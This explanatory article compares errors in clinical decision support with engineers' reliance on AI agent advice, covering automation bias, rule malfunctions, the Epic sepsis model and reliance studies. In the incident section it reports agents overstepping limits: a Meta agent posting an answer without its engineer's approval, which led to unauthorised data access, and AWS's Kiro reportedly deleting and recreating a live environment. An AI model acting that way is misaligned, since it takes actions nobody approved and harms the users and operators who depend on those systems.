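# Lessons from clinical decision support errors for engineers trusting agent advice

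## What decision support is and how engineers use agent advice

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician patient-specific advice, warnings or risk estimates at the time of a decision. The first such computer systems, which date from the 1970s, were slow to use and mostly stayed inside universities, according to *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (2020) by Sutton, Pincock and colleagues. *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a federally funded primer from AHRQ PSNet, reports that by 2017 more than 90% of US hospitals had electronic health records with some form of CDS. The advice is sometimes wrong, and researchers have spent decades measuring how clinicians respond when it is.

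Software engineers have come to a similar position much more recently. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to work through a technical task in several steps and gives an engineer reports or recommendations. When an agent reports that last night's configuration change brought a service down, the engineer must decide whether to undo the change, much as a doctor must decide whether to act on a drug warning. How close the comparison is depends on the kind of advice.

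### A drug order and a warning

A doctor orders digoxin, a heart drug that becomes more dangerous when the patient's potassium is low, using software that has access to the patient's laboratory results. Sutton and colleagues describe three parts of such a system. A knowledge base stores rules, such as one that triggers a warning if the order is for digoxin and the last potassium result is below the limit. An inference engine applies the rules to the patient's data. A communication mechanism, usually the record system's own screen, shows the doctor the result. This standard case is among the examples in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices.

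The doctor can accept the warning and, for instance, correct the potassium before giving the drug, or override it and send the order as written. Overriding may well be the better choice if, for example, a nurse gave potassium an hour ago and the record still shows the old result.

The warning is a recommendation, which here means any output that proposes what the person should conclude or do. It can reach the doctor in several ways. An interruptive alert stops the work until the user responds. A passive alert, such as a line of coloured text beside the order, needs no response. A hard stop is an alert that the user cannot dismiss alone, so the order stays blocked unless someone else, such as a pharmacist, releases it.

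Hospitals that track alerts usually report the override rate, the share of alerts where the user proceeds against the advice. Expert reviewers sometimes check the charts and classify an override as inappropriate if they judge that it was wrong for that patient. They can also calculate the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that point to a real problem. When alerts are too frequent or mostly irrelevant, clinicians respond less and less, even to the valid ones, a decline called alert fatigue.

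On average, CDS improves care modestly. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) pooled 122 controlled trials in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* and found that CDS raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. In the 30 trials that also reported clinical results, such as whether blood pressure reached its target, the median gain was 0.3 percentage points.

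Drug warnings are the most familiar form of CDS. Another form is the risk score, which estimates the chance of a future event. One of the FDA's examples estimates a patient's risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. An image reader marks or classifies something on a scan that a radiologist is also reading. In language-model consultation, the clinician describes a case in ordinary words and gets an answer in prose. *Black Box Warning*, an early discussion of such consultation in infectious disease, anticipated that clinicians would follow fluent but wrong answers, for example by starting HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection. Unlike the digoxin warning, image readers and language models run on patterns learned from data, so the doctor has no single rule to look up and compare with the chart.

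### Following advice, and following it well

Advice can be right or wrong, and the person can follow it or not.

| | The person follows it | The person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct reliance | Wrongful rejection |
| **The advice is wrong** | Commission error | Correct rejection |

A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation. A doctor makes one by withholding a drug the patient needs because of a digoxin warning based on an outdated potassium result. A doctor who notices the date of the result and orders the drug anyway has made a correct rejection.

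There is a further kind of failure that the table has no room for, because it involves no advice at all. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose another hospital measured the low potassium and the result never reached this one's records. The rule does not fire, and the doctor takes the absence of a warning as a clearance. (Readers who go on to the medical literature should know that the words have another use there. AHRQ PSNet applies them to prescribing itself, so that ordering too high a dose is an error of commission and forgetting a preventive drug is an error of omission, whatever the software did.)

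Automation bias is the use of automated advice as a substitute for searching for and weighing information oneself. It is a way of working that sometimes leads to errors, but either can occur without the other. A doctor can check a recommendation carefully, miss the flaw and make a commission error without automation bias. A doctor who accepts every recommendation unread is showing automation bias, but can go months without a bad result because the advice happens to be good.

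This is why the rate at which people accept advice reveals so little. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 80 are right. A discerning doctor follows those 80 and rejects the other 20. An indifferent doctor also follows 80, but picks them without regard to quality, and so can expect to follow 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 80%. The indifferent doctor has made 16 commission errors and 16 wrongful rejections, and the discerning doctor has made none. In general, if *p* is the share of advice that is right, *a* the rate at which a person follows right advice and *b* the rate at which the person follows wrong advice, then

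acceptance rate = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

One observed number cannot determine both *a* and *b*, so researchers often measure reliance on good and bad outputs separately, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes. Override rates have the same problem, since they count rejections of good and bad advice together. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed 382 drug alerts from a Seoul emergency department. Doctors had overridden 92.9% of them, and nearly all of those overrides were justified.

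A full count of the four outcomes doesn't show whether the advice changed the person's mind. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and set out the possible combinations of first decision, advice and final decision. For example, two doctors might follow the same wrong advice, one giving up a correct answer and the other having been wrong from the start. Both commit a commission error, but the advice damaged only the first doctor's decision and merely failed to correct the second's.

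*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two ratios that cover only the cases in which advice could make a difference. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the advice, out of those where the person began wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person began right and the advice was wrong. Computing either ratio requires recording the person's first answer before the advice appears. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included a design of this sort. Twenty of the 22 used novices as participants, which is a reason for caution in applying their results to doctors or engineers.

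In clinical practice, a drug alert appears after the doctor has typed the order, so the doctor's first decision is already recorded. But much of what agents give engineers arrives before the engineers have made any decision.

### What agents hand to engineers

When an online service fails, an on-call engineer has to find out why and get it running again. Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026), in *ARGUS*, built an agent for this work and showed its output to six engineers at a company. The agent has read-only access to logs and measurements, and it posts a message in the team's incident chat channel. The message gives the likely cause and an explanation, a list of evidence with the source of each item, numbered fixes with commands to run, and a confidence label. All six engineers used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis, so they had no earlier answer to show what they would have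 concluded alone.

A message like this holds several recommendations, and some can be right while others are wrong. In one test, a server was trying to download a version of a packaged program that did not exist. The agent diagnosed this correctly but proposed a command that would have searched Amazon's store of such packages, although the package came from a different store, Docker Hub. An engineer who trusted the whole message would have been right to rely on the diagnosis but would have made a commission error by using the command. The engineers seem to have noticed the difference, since all six questioned the fixes more than the diagnosis. One told the researchers, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it."

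Larger systems of the same kind are in daily use. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that has supported several thousand incidents, with people deciding what to do about each one. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026), eight on-call engineers worked for eight weeks with an agent active on every incident, and the researchers stressed to the engineers that they remained the decision-makers. Doctors who use decision support are also formally the decision-makers. The FDA distinguishes software that informs a clinician's judgement from software that replaces or directs it.

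Diagnosing an outage is only one kind of advice agents give. The table lists the common kinds beside their closest clinical counterparts.

| What the engineer receives | Nearest clinical form | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of an outage | Diagnostic support or language-model consultation | It often arrives unasked, before the engineer has a view |
| Command to run | Suggested drug and dose | Some commands only look something up and change nothing |
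| Configuration change | Treatment plan awaiting a signature | The engineer can see exactly what will differ from the present state |
| Code review comment | Image reader's mark on a scan, delivered as a passive alert | The engineer can run the code to see whether the comment is right |
| Permission prompt | Interruptive alert | Clicking through approves the agent's action |

Some commands are much riskier than others. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes a system called Xpert that recommends database queries to engineers during an incident. A bad query wastes a few minutes, but a bad restart or delete command can make the outage worse, and the two may look much alike on the screen.

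A code review comment points to a line in a programmer's change that a colleague has yet to approve, and describes a possible fault. Like a radiologist with a marked scan, the reviewer can see the raw material and could have found the fault without help. Both may also miss faults that were not marked. If the agent has commented on three lines, a hurried reviewer may read only those three.

A permission prompt is a request by an agent for a person's approval before it takes an action. Like an interruptive alert, it stops the work and goes away with a click, but the resemblance is misleading because a hurried click has the opposite effect. A drug alert warns against something the doctor has already decided to do, so clicking past it rejects the advice, whereas approving a permission prompt follows the agent's proposal. The same habit of clicking to get on with the job therefore leads to wrongful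 rejections in the hospital and to commission errors, in which bad advice is followed, among engineers. A 90% override rate for alerts and a 90% approval rate for prompts could reflect the same behaviour.

Risk scores have no close equivalent in the table; the nearest is the confidence label on a diagnosis. A risk score can be well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among patients with a stated risk of 10%, for example, about one in ten should have the event. The label that Senja and colleagues designed follows a fixed rule, based on how many of the agent's data requests succeeded and how many kinds of background material it found. It measures how complete the evidence was, but some of the engineers wanted to know whether the diagnosis was correct.

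Omission errors also occur in engineering. One engineer recalled a real incident in which the agent correctly reported that a server could not fetch a package. An automatic clean-up policy had deleted the package, but the agent had no access to the system that held the policy, and its message did not indicate that anything was missing. Ghosh and colleagues describe a related problem, in which an agent's query times out and the agent treats the empty result as proof that the symptom is absent.

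### Six conditions for comparing the two

How far a hospital finding should hold for engineers depends on how much effort it takes to check the advice, how easily an action based on it can be undone, how quickly feedback arrives, how often the advice is wrong, how much advice there is, and how skilled the person is relative to the adviser.

Programmers' largest advantage over doctors is that they can independently check whether a recommendation is right with less time and effort. They can run automatic tests on a suggested fix before merging it into the shared code, whereas a doctor cannot test how a drug will affect a patient before giving it to them. The tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, but they take little effort to run and give the same result each time.

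Some clinical advice is quick to check. A clinician can check the digoxin warning by looking at one laboratory result. But the FDA does not accept that clinicians can independently review the basis of software meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because they are unlikely to have the time. Engineers face the same urgency during an outage, and they also lack the programmer's tests. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a coding agent usually works in a stable setting with a repeatable test, while an outage presents an incomplete symptom in a system that keeps changing. If the agent finds nothing, the engineer keeps investigating, but a plausible, unsupported cause can send the engineer the wrong way while the service stays down.

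Engineers can also usually undo an action more easily than doctors can. A programmer can usually restore the previous version of the code in minutes, while a doctor can only treat the effects of a drug once the patient has swallowed it. In operations, engineers ended some of the incidents at Meta by undoing a change or moving traffic elsewhere, but others required them to repair data or retrain a model.

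The delay before feedback varies widely in both medicine and engineering. A surgeon who relies on the lung-transplant score waits 90 days, or a year, to learn how one patient fared, and one outcome is little evidence of whether the score was good. A programmer whose change breaks the tests knows almost at once. But Ghosh and colleagues also describe faults in one part of a system that appear later in another part as a slow statistical drift. By then, an engineer may have forgotten which recommendation caused the fault.

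The accuracy of the advice varies widely between systems. In the Seoul sample, only 28 of the 382 drug alerts suited the patient, a PPV of 7.3%, though Park and colleagues had deliberately drawn the sample from 20 alerts that doctors often overrode. Meta's agent found the exact cause in 45% of the investigations that reviewers could score, and gave at least a useful direction in 60%. The agent that Senja and colleagues built named the right cause in all ten of its tests, but the researchers had planted those faults in a test system, so Meta's figures are the better guide to working conditions. People learn to dismiss advice that is nearly always wrong, while highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, as *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes. Engineers whose agent is right about half the time can't safely dismiss its advice or accept it unchecked.

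The volume of advice varies more among kinds of engineering advice than between engineering and medicine. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019) cites one study in which primary care clinicians received more than 100 alerts a day, and another in which monitors in one hospital's intensive care units produced 187 warnings per patient per day. The busiest engineer Senja and colleagues interviewed handled about 30 incidents a month. If an agent diagnosed each of them, that engineer would get about one diagnosis a day, which would not cause the alert fatigue that clinicians experience. Permission prompts might, because an agent can issue many of them during a single task.

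The effect of advice also depends on the person's skill, and the people who gain most from it are the least able to tell when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a mammogram experiment in which wrong suggestions misled radiologists at every level of experience, though the most experienced were misled least. Among the engineers, a newcomer who had been there three months found that the agent's message explained an unfamiliar messaging system clearly enough to show the next step. Engineers estimated that the agent saved 20 to 30 minutes on such problems and two to five minutes on routine ones. A senior colleague thought the tool added little when engineers already knew the answer from experience.

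The engineer's advantages in checking, undoing and learning quickly come largely from having a copy of the system to work on. A production system (the live one that customers use) often has no faithful copy. Ghosh and colleagues replay old incidents from saved data to compare versions of their agent, but they say a replay cannot reproduce live permissions, delays or traffic limits. A fix that works on a copy may therefore still fail in production, and in that respect the engineer is no better off than the doctor.

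Access rights are arguably worse. If an agent recommends giving a program wider access than it needs, the program will work and every test will pass. Engineers get no feedback until somebody misuses the access, and withdrawing it then does not recover leaked data. The six engineers in the study by Senja and colleagues appear to have had a similar concern when they described how they would let an agent do more over time. None of them proposed full autonomy, and they would start with a list of approved commands and then allow changes that can only restrict access, with a person approving actions before the agent carries them out.

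## Where wrong recommendations come from

A digoxin warning based on an old potassium result is wrong about one patient, but a software fault can repeat an error for every patient a rule covers. Researchers call such a fault a malfunction, meaning that the decision support does not work as its designers intended or expected. Doctors usually cannot see the rule behind the advice they receive.

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where they had access to the alert logs, the source code and the people who built the system. To estimate the size of each fault, they fitted a trend to the alert counts from days when the alert worked and used it to predict how many alerts should have appeared while it was broken.

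| Alert | What went wrong | Estimated effect | Duration | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's internal code changed | 9,774 alerts too few | Over three years | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone edited the rule, apparently by mistake | 176,708 too few | 850 days | Researchers graphed old alert counts |
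| All reminders | A software upgrade | 859,182 too many | A few days | Users complained immediately |
| Antiplatelet drug for heart patients | An outside service failed | 69,592 too many | 19 days | Users complained almost immediately |

One patient can trigger the same alert many times, so there were fewer patients than alerts. Users noticed the extra alerts at once, but nobody noticed the missing ones for years.

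### Rules that fall out of date

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, can disturb the thyroid, so the hospital wants patients taking it to have a yearly thyroid test. The rule for the reminder identified the drug by its internal code, 40. In November 2009 the code became 7099 in another part of the record system, and nobody updated the rule.

For a year this had no visible effect, because the reminder applies only to patients who have taken the drug for at least that long. The number of reminders then fell slowly, because newer patients triggered none but those who had started the drug before the change kept the old code and still triggered them. In February 2013, while one of the researchers was demonstrating the reminder, it failed to appear for test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital fixed the rule the next day.

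Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) collected 68 malfunctions from 14 US sites for *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*. In ten of them, someone had introduced a new code or term without updating the rule that depended on it. One medical center had a reminder to check blood levels of carbamazepine. When a new brand came on the market, the center added it to the list of drugs that doctors could order but not to the rule, so patients on the new brand got no reminders. An analyst found the fault indirectly, after noticing that prescriptions for an older brand had suddenly dipped.

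A changed code can also produce wrong advice that a doctor might follow. A hospital laboratory adopted a newer thyroid test and renamed the result from "TSH" to "TSH3". The decision support rule kept searching for the old name, so it recommended the test for patients who had just had it.

Sometimes a hospital changes its practice while the software stays the same. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert at the Mayo Clinic for patients whose isolation precautions did not match their infection. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no change to the software. It is debatable whether the advice had become wrong. Nurses at the site with most of the overrides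 thought checking isolation was the infection control team's job, and the researchers recommended sending the alert only to that team.

### Edits, upgrades and outside services

Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children. At Brigham and Women's, the reminder for two-year-olds dwindled and then stopped in 2009, while the reminders for children aged one, three and four continued. Wright and colleagues noticed the gap years later, when the amiodarone case prompted them to graph all 201 active alerts.

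Finding the cause was hard. Staff were supposed to record every edit in a change log, but it contained none for this rule since 2006. An automatic log contained edits, but a software fault made it impossible to put them in order. The researchers finally had old backup tapes restored and compared the rule before and after it failed. Someone had added two conditions, one on the patient's sex and one on smoking, without filling in which values to accept. The system treated an unfilled condition as false, so the rule could never fire. In 2011 someone removed the conditions, again without recording the change, and the reminders resumed. The hospital had apparently repaired the rule without learning how long it had been broken.

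The researchers suspect that an analyst meant to edit a different rule. If so, the analyst would have tested that rule and found that it worked. Software engineers guard against this with regression tests, which check after every change that the parts nobody meant to touch still work. The hospital had no such tests for its rules.

A software upgrade that was supposed to be harmless set off more than 850,000 extra reminders. A programmer had added a command to make the code easier to maintain. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy then filled with suggestions for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests. Advice this absurd is unlikely to hurt anyone, because no doctor will follow it.

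The antiplatelet reminder was more dangerous because each wrong recommendation was plausible. Antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin help prevent clots, and the reminder recommended one for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking any. It relied on a separate service to identify which drugs were antiplatelets. After someone restarted the service's server, a database fault caused the service to identify none. The reminder then appeared for every patient with the disease, including those already on aspirin, and a doctor who did not check the drug list could have prescribed a second antiplatelet. Users complained almost immediately, but the teams needed nearly three weeks to find and fix the cause because it was outside the reminder's own rule.

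Of the 68 malfunctions in the larger collection, 37 had been there since the hospital switched the rule on. The two most common causes were mistakes in implementing a sound design (14 cases) and mistakes in the design itself (11). Seven more arose when staff moved rules from a test system to the live one. Some organisations had to rebuild each rule by hand in the live system, and some forbade testing there, so they had no easy way to find out whether the rule worked.

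These counts don't show how common each fault is, since most of the cases came from people who had noticed and remembered them. The evidence on overall frequency is also thin. Wright, Hickman and colleagues surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of a hospital's clinical software. Of these, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and 11 saw four or more a year. The sample was small, and the researchers did not claim it was representative.

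### Missing context

Even a correctly maintained rule can use only data it receives in a form it can process. A rule written for numeric potassium results may fail when the laboratory enters "specimen hemolyzed", meaning that damaged blood cells have spoiled the sample. At one site, an alert kept recommending insulin for emergency patients who had already received it, because a logic error made the alert miss some earlier doses.

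Designers also often overlook the way a patient takes a drug. One alert was meant for patients who inhale fluticasone, a steroid, but its builder didn't specify the route, so it also appeared for people using the nasal spray. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine such malfunctions, some with needless alerts and others with missing ones.

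In 33 of the 68 cases, an alert appeared when it should not have, and in 18 it did not appear when it should have. In another 14, the alert appeared for the right patients but recommended the wrong action or displayed the wrong text. The remaining three only slowed the record system down. A missing alert can lead to an omission error, and a needless or wrongly worded alert can lead to a commission error.

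Agents lack context in similar ways. The agent that Senja and colleagues tested could not see the clean-up policy that had deleted a package. Fortune (2026) reported that when agents reason for a long time without checking the real system, their assumptions about its state gradually drift from the truth, and they then issue commands based on those assumptions. A hospital rule reads the chart each time it runs, so it can use an outdated result but does not build up assumptions in this way.

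### The Epic sepsis model

A statistical model can give poor advice when patients differ from those it learned from, even if every part works as designed. The best-studied example is a model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, a large maker of hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and each hospital sets the score that triggers an alert.

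Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the Epic model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. One of these tests, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), found that the model performed poorly in two county emergency departments.

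One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so part of the score reflected that suspicion. In 2022, Epic released a second version that addressed earlier criticisms of the method and that each hospital could adjust using data from its own past patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the original and updated versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The updated version did better at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. At the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases, its PPV was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. Even with the updated version, roughly three quarters or more of the patients flagged did not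 develop sepsis.

The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases varied widely, from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A patient with a score of 20 would therefore set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or miss many of its cases, even though all four health systems had already adjusted the model to their own patients.

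Missing context reduced the benefit further. The model is unreliable in the first hour unless the patient has had a complete blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began within that hour in patients who had not had the test, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. If those cases are counted as missed, the threshold that catches 60% of cases catches only about 42%.

A doctor on the ward could hardly have discovered this, because a false alarm from a poor model looks the same as one from a good model. Telling the models apart requires comparing thousands of scores with what happened to the patients. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without making this comparison. According to Epic, 95 organisations were using the new version by August 2025 and more than 100 were still using the original. Engineers should be wary of an agent's accuracy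 figures from another company's systems, since the agent may do much worse on their own systems.

### The Amazon and Meta incidents

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week. In one, shoppers could not check out or see prices or their account details for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises what the Financial Times and CNBC learned from internal documents. A draft for a meeting on the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as one factor in a series of incidents going back months, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop.

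Amazon disputed much of this in a public statement. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon nevertheless called the cause unrelated to AI, arguing that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. It also denied adding new approval requirements for engineers who use AI, and said it had updated its internal guidance. The statement leaves out which incident this was, what the advice was and how old the wiki page was.

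Amazon's description fits the definition of a commission error. The incident also resembles the amiodarone case more than the words "user error" suggest, because in both cases the advice depended on information that nobody had updated. Wright and colleagues treated the outdated code as a fault in the decision support and looked for others like it. Amazon may well have done the same with its wiki, but its public explanation focuses on the engineer's error and the systems that let it spread.

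The incident at Meta happened in the same month. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to OODA Loop's *Meta is having trouble with rogue AI agents*, which draws on reporting by The Information, the employee who had asked the question then acted on the answer. For almost two hours, this gave engineers access to large amounts of company and user data that they had no permission to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

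A Meta spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that the company had no evidence of anyone exploiting the access. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* quotes the spokesperson as saying that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, since a footer labeled it that way and the employee's own reply on the thread showed it. The spokesperson also said that the agent had only answered a question, and that the incident would not have happened "had the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks".

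That is probably true, but it applies to almost any commission error and does not explain why the answer was wrong. Landymore reports only that the answer contained "inaccurate information", which could mean an old source, a missing fact about Meta's systems or something the agent made up. The reply also omits how the answer reached the forum. If the agent had shown it only to the engineer who asked for the analysis, that engineer could have read it first and perhaps caught the mistake. Why the employee did not check the answer is a separate question.

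In an earlier outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, an agent acted by itself. The Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error'* that in December 2025 engineers let a coding agent called Kiro make changes to a live system. Four people familiar with the matter said Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. Amazon replied that a misconfigured access role caused the outage, that it affected one cost-tracking service in one region, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It has since required a colleague's review for access to live systems. Kiro could do damage without anyone believing a wrong recommendation, so the remedy was to limit what it could do. At Meta, the agent had changed nothing in the affected systems, so limits on its access to them would not have helped.

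Outages in November 2026 that the press also linked to AI had a different cause. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that IT teams were rushing to fix security flaws that AI had found, and that some of the patches caused failures. The AI could have been right about a flaw even if the patch for it broke the system.

### How agents' errors differ from hospital malfunctions

Stale sources are probably harder to control with an agent than with a hospital rule. A rule depends on a fixed list of codes, so correcting the list corrects every later alert. An agent may draw on any page it can search, including pages that nobody thinks of as part of an advice system. An engineer who opens an old wiki page may notice its date or a reference to a system that no longer exists. If an agent confidently summarizes the page instead, the engineer may not see those clues.

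Silent changes are a risk for agents too. A supplier can replace the underlying model, a colleague can edit the agent's instructions, or another team can rename a service, all without changing anything on the engineer's screen. A change for the worse is harder to recognise in an agent than in a rule, which tends to fail the same way each time it breaks, because an agent's answers already vary in wording and content.

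Agents can also reason badly from good information. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes using the company's AI model, Claude, during outages. Palcuie rates Claude as superhuman at reading logs but finds that it still has trouble telling a cause from a correlation. Such an agent might wrongly blame a configuration change for an error that began just after it. With a hospital rule, a person did the reasoning when writing it, so the nearest equivalent is a mistake in the rule's design.

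There is no general figure for how often agents' advice is wrong. The closest measure is a test of their programming work, *FrontierCode 2.0*, which Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, launched in October 2026. It grades changes written by AI on whether a project's maintainers would merge them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison.

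Maintainers may reject a change that works because it is hard to read or does not suit the project, and they may merge one with a fault that nobody has found yet. The tasks in a test are also not a sample of the questions that engineers ask at work. Most importantly, a diagnosis of an outage is a different kind of output from a code change. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that about half of what an agent tells an engineer is wrong.

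### How hospitals find faults, and what engineers could copy

Hospitals rely mostly on users to report malfunctions. Users found 37 of the 68 malfunctions in the larger collection, and 24 of the 29 officers in the survey had learned of malfunctions from user reports. But users seldom report an alert that fails to appear, and the faults they do know about may not reach the people who maintain the system. At Brigham and Women's, the researchers were surprised that users often knew about malfunctions that the developers and safety leaders were mostly unaware of.

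A better way to find missing alerts is to count how often each alert fires per day and look for sudden jumps, drops and gaps. This revealed 17 of the 68 malfunctions. At one hospital, a connection fault stopped all advice from an outside service that judged whether scans were appropriate. Nobody complained in the four days it lasted, but an automatic monitor detected that one alert had dropped from over 1,000 firings a day to zero. The method can miss a rule that was wrong from its first day, because there is no normal rate to compare it with. It also missed the amiodarone reminder, which declined too gradually to stand out.

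Override comments, the reasons that users type when they reject an alert, revealed another five faults. A researcher found the insulin fault after noticing that doctors kept writing "Patient already received insulin". Such a comment is more helpful than a count because it points to the missing fact, but users can comment only on alerts that appear.

Someone then has to decide whether to correct, narrow or retire a faulty rule. At the Mayo Clinic, 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides, so a panel of more than 30 experts could review the worst ones in a single session. None of them knew the isolation alert well, and the researchers concluded that each alert needs a named owner after it goes live. Switching rules on and off by hand is also risky. One hospital's flu vaccination reminder never appeared in two separate years because the person who enabled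 it each season was on leave.

For an agent, the closest equivalent to an alert log would be a record of every document and query behind each recommendation. If a wiki page turned out to be wrong, the team could find the earlier advice that relied on it and warn the people who received it. The record would also show when the agent had stopped using an important source, or when a query that used to return data had started returning nothing. Engineers' corrections in an incident channel could serve as override comments if somebody collected and read them. Retiring a rule would correspond to removing an old page from the agent's search, which is easier if every page has an owner and a review date.

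Counting works less well for agents because there are fewer cases to count. If a busy engineer handled 30 incidents a month and an agent gave a useful direction in 60% of them, the average would be 18, but chance alone could move the monthly count anywhere between about 13 and 23. A real decline could go unnoticed for months, although a large company could detect it sooner by pooling results from many teams.

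Engineers can work around this by testing the agent on cases whose answers they already know. Wright and colleagues recommend that someone other than the builder test rules, including those nobody edited, in the live system after every change or major upgrade. An engineering team could similarly replay past incidents whenever the model, its instructions or its documents change. It would also have to review the expected answers periodically, since the correct fix for last year's outage may be wrong for this year's system.

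## How often people follow wrong recommendations

Doctors and engineers will receive some wrong recommendations however well an organisation maintains its software. The best-known estimate of how these affect decisions comes from a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt. According to a summary on the blog Ethical Psychology (2026), the review covered 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and human-computer interaction, and found that wrong advice from clinical decision support raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

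The 26% figure comes from only four studies, and it does not mean that people follow 26% of wrong advice. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, a doctoral thesis (Goddard, 2012), sets out the calculation. In three of the studies, clinicians read electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), some with a computer's wrong interpretation attached and some without. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated or handwritten orders for children's drug infusions.

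People made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%) with the computer's output, and made the same mistake in 172 of 407 (42%) without it. The wrong output therefore added about 12 bad decisions per 100. The weighted average of the four studies' risk ratios is 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). The nurses' study fits poorly because a computer-generated order is hardly advice about whether the order is correct, but leaving it out barely changes the percentages.

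Goddard considers it clearer to measure how often people gave up a right answer after consulting the system. In four other studies, this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. These percentages understate how often people follow wrong advice, because they are shares of all cases, including those where the system was right. The advice could still help overall. In one of these studies, clinicians' share of right answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though 7% of their answers changed from right to wrong.

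### Medical students and false alerts

A more informative design gives the same people correct advice, incorrect advice and none. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues used this design in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student used a simulated prescribing system to treat nine fictional patients. Each case had a short history and a list of three or eight drugs to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

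In three cases, the system gave correct support by flagging only the dangerous drug. In another three, it gave incorrect support by failing to flag the dangerous drug and flagging a safe one instead. In the remaining three, it gave no support, and the students knew this. The students could respond to an alert by removing the drug or by giving a reason and prescribing it anyway.

The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that students "should always double check with the inbuilt drug information reference". Each alert gave direct access to that reference. If an alert and the reference disagreed, the students were to believe the reference.

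| Support | Prescribed the dangerous drug (omission error) | Left out the safe drug (commission error) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped a great deal, because the students missed almost half of the dangers on their own. But when the system gave a false alert, they withheld a drug the patient needed in nearly two-thirds of cases, even though information showing the drug was safe was readily available. They were also much worse at noticing a danger when the system failed to flag it than when they had no system.

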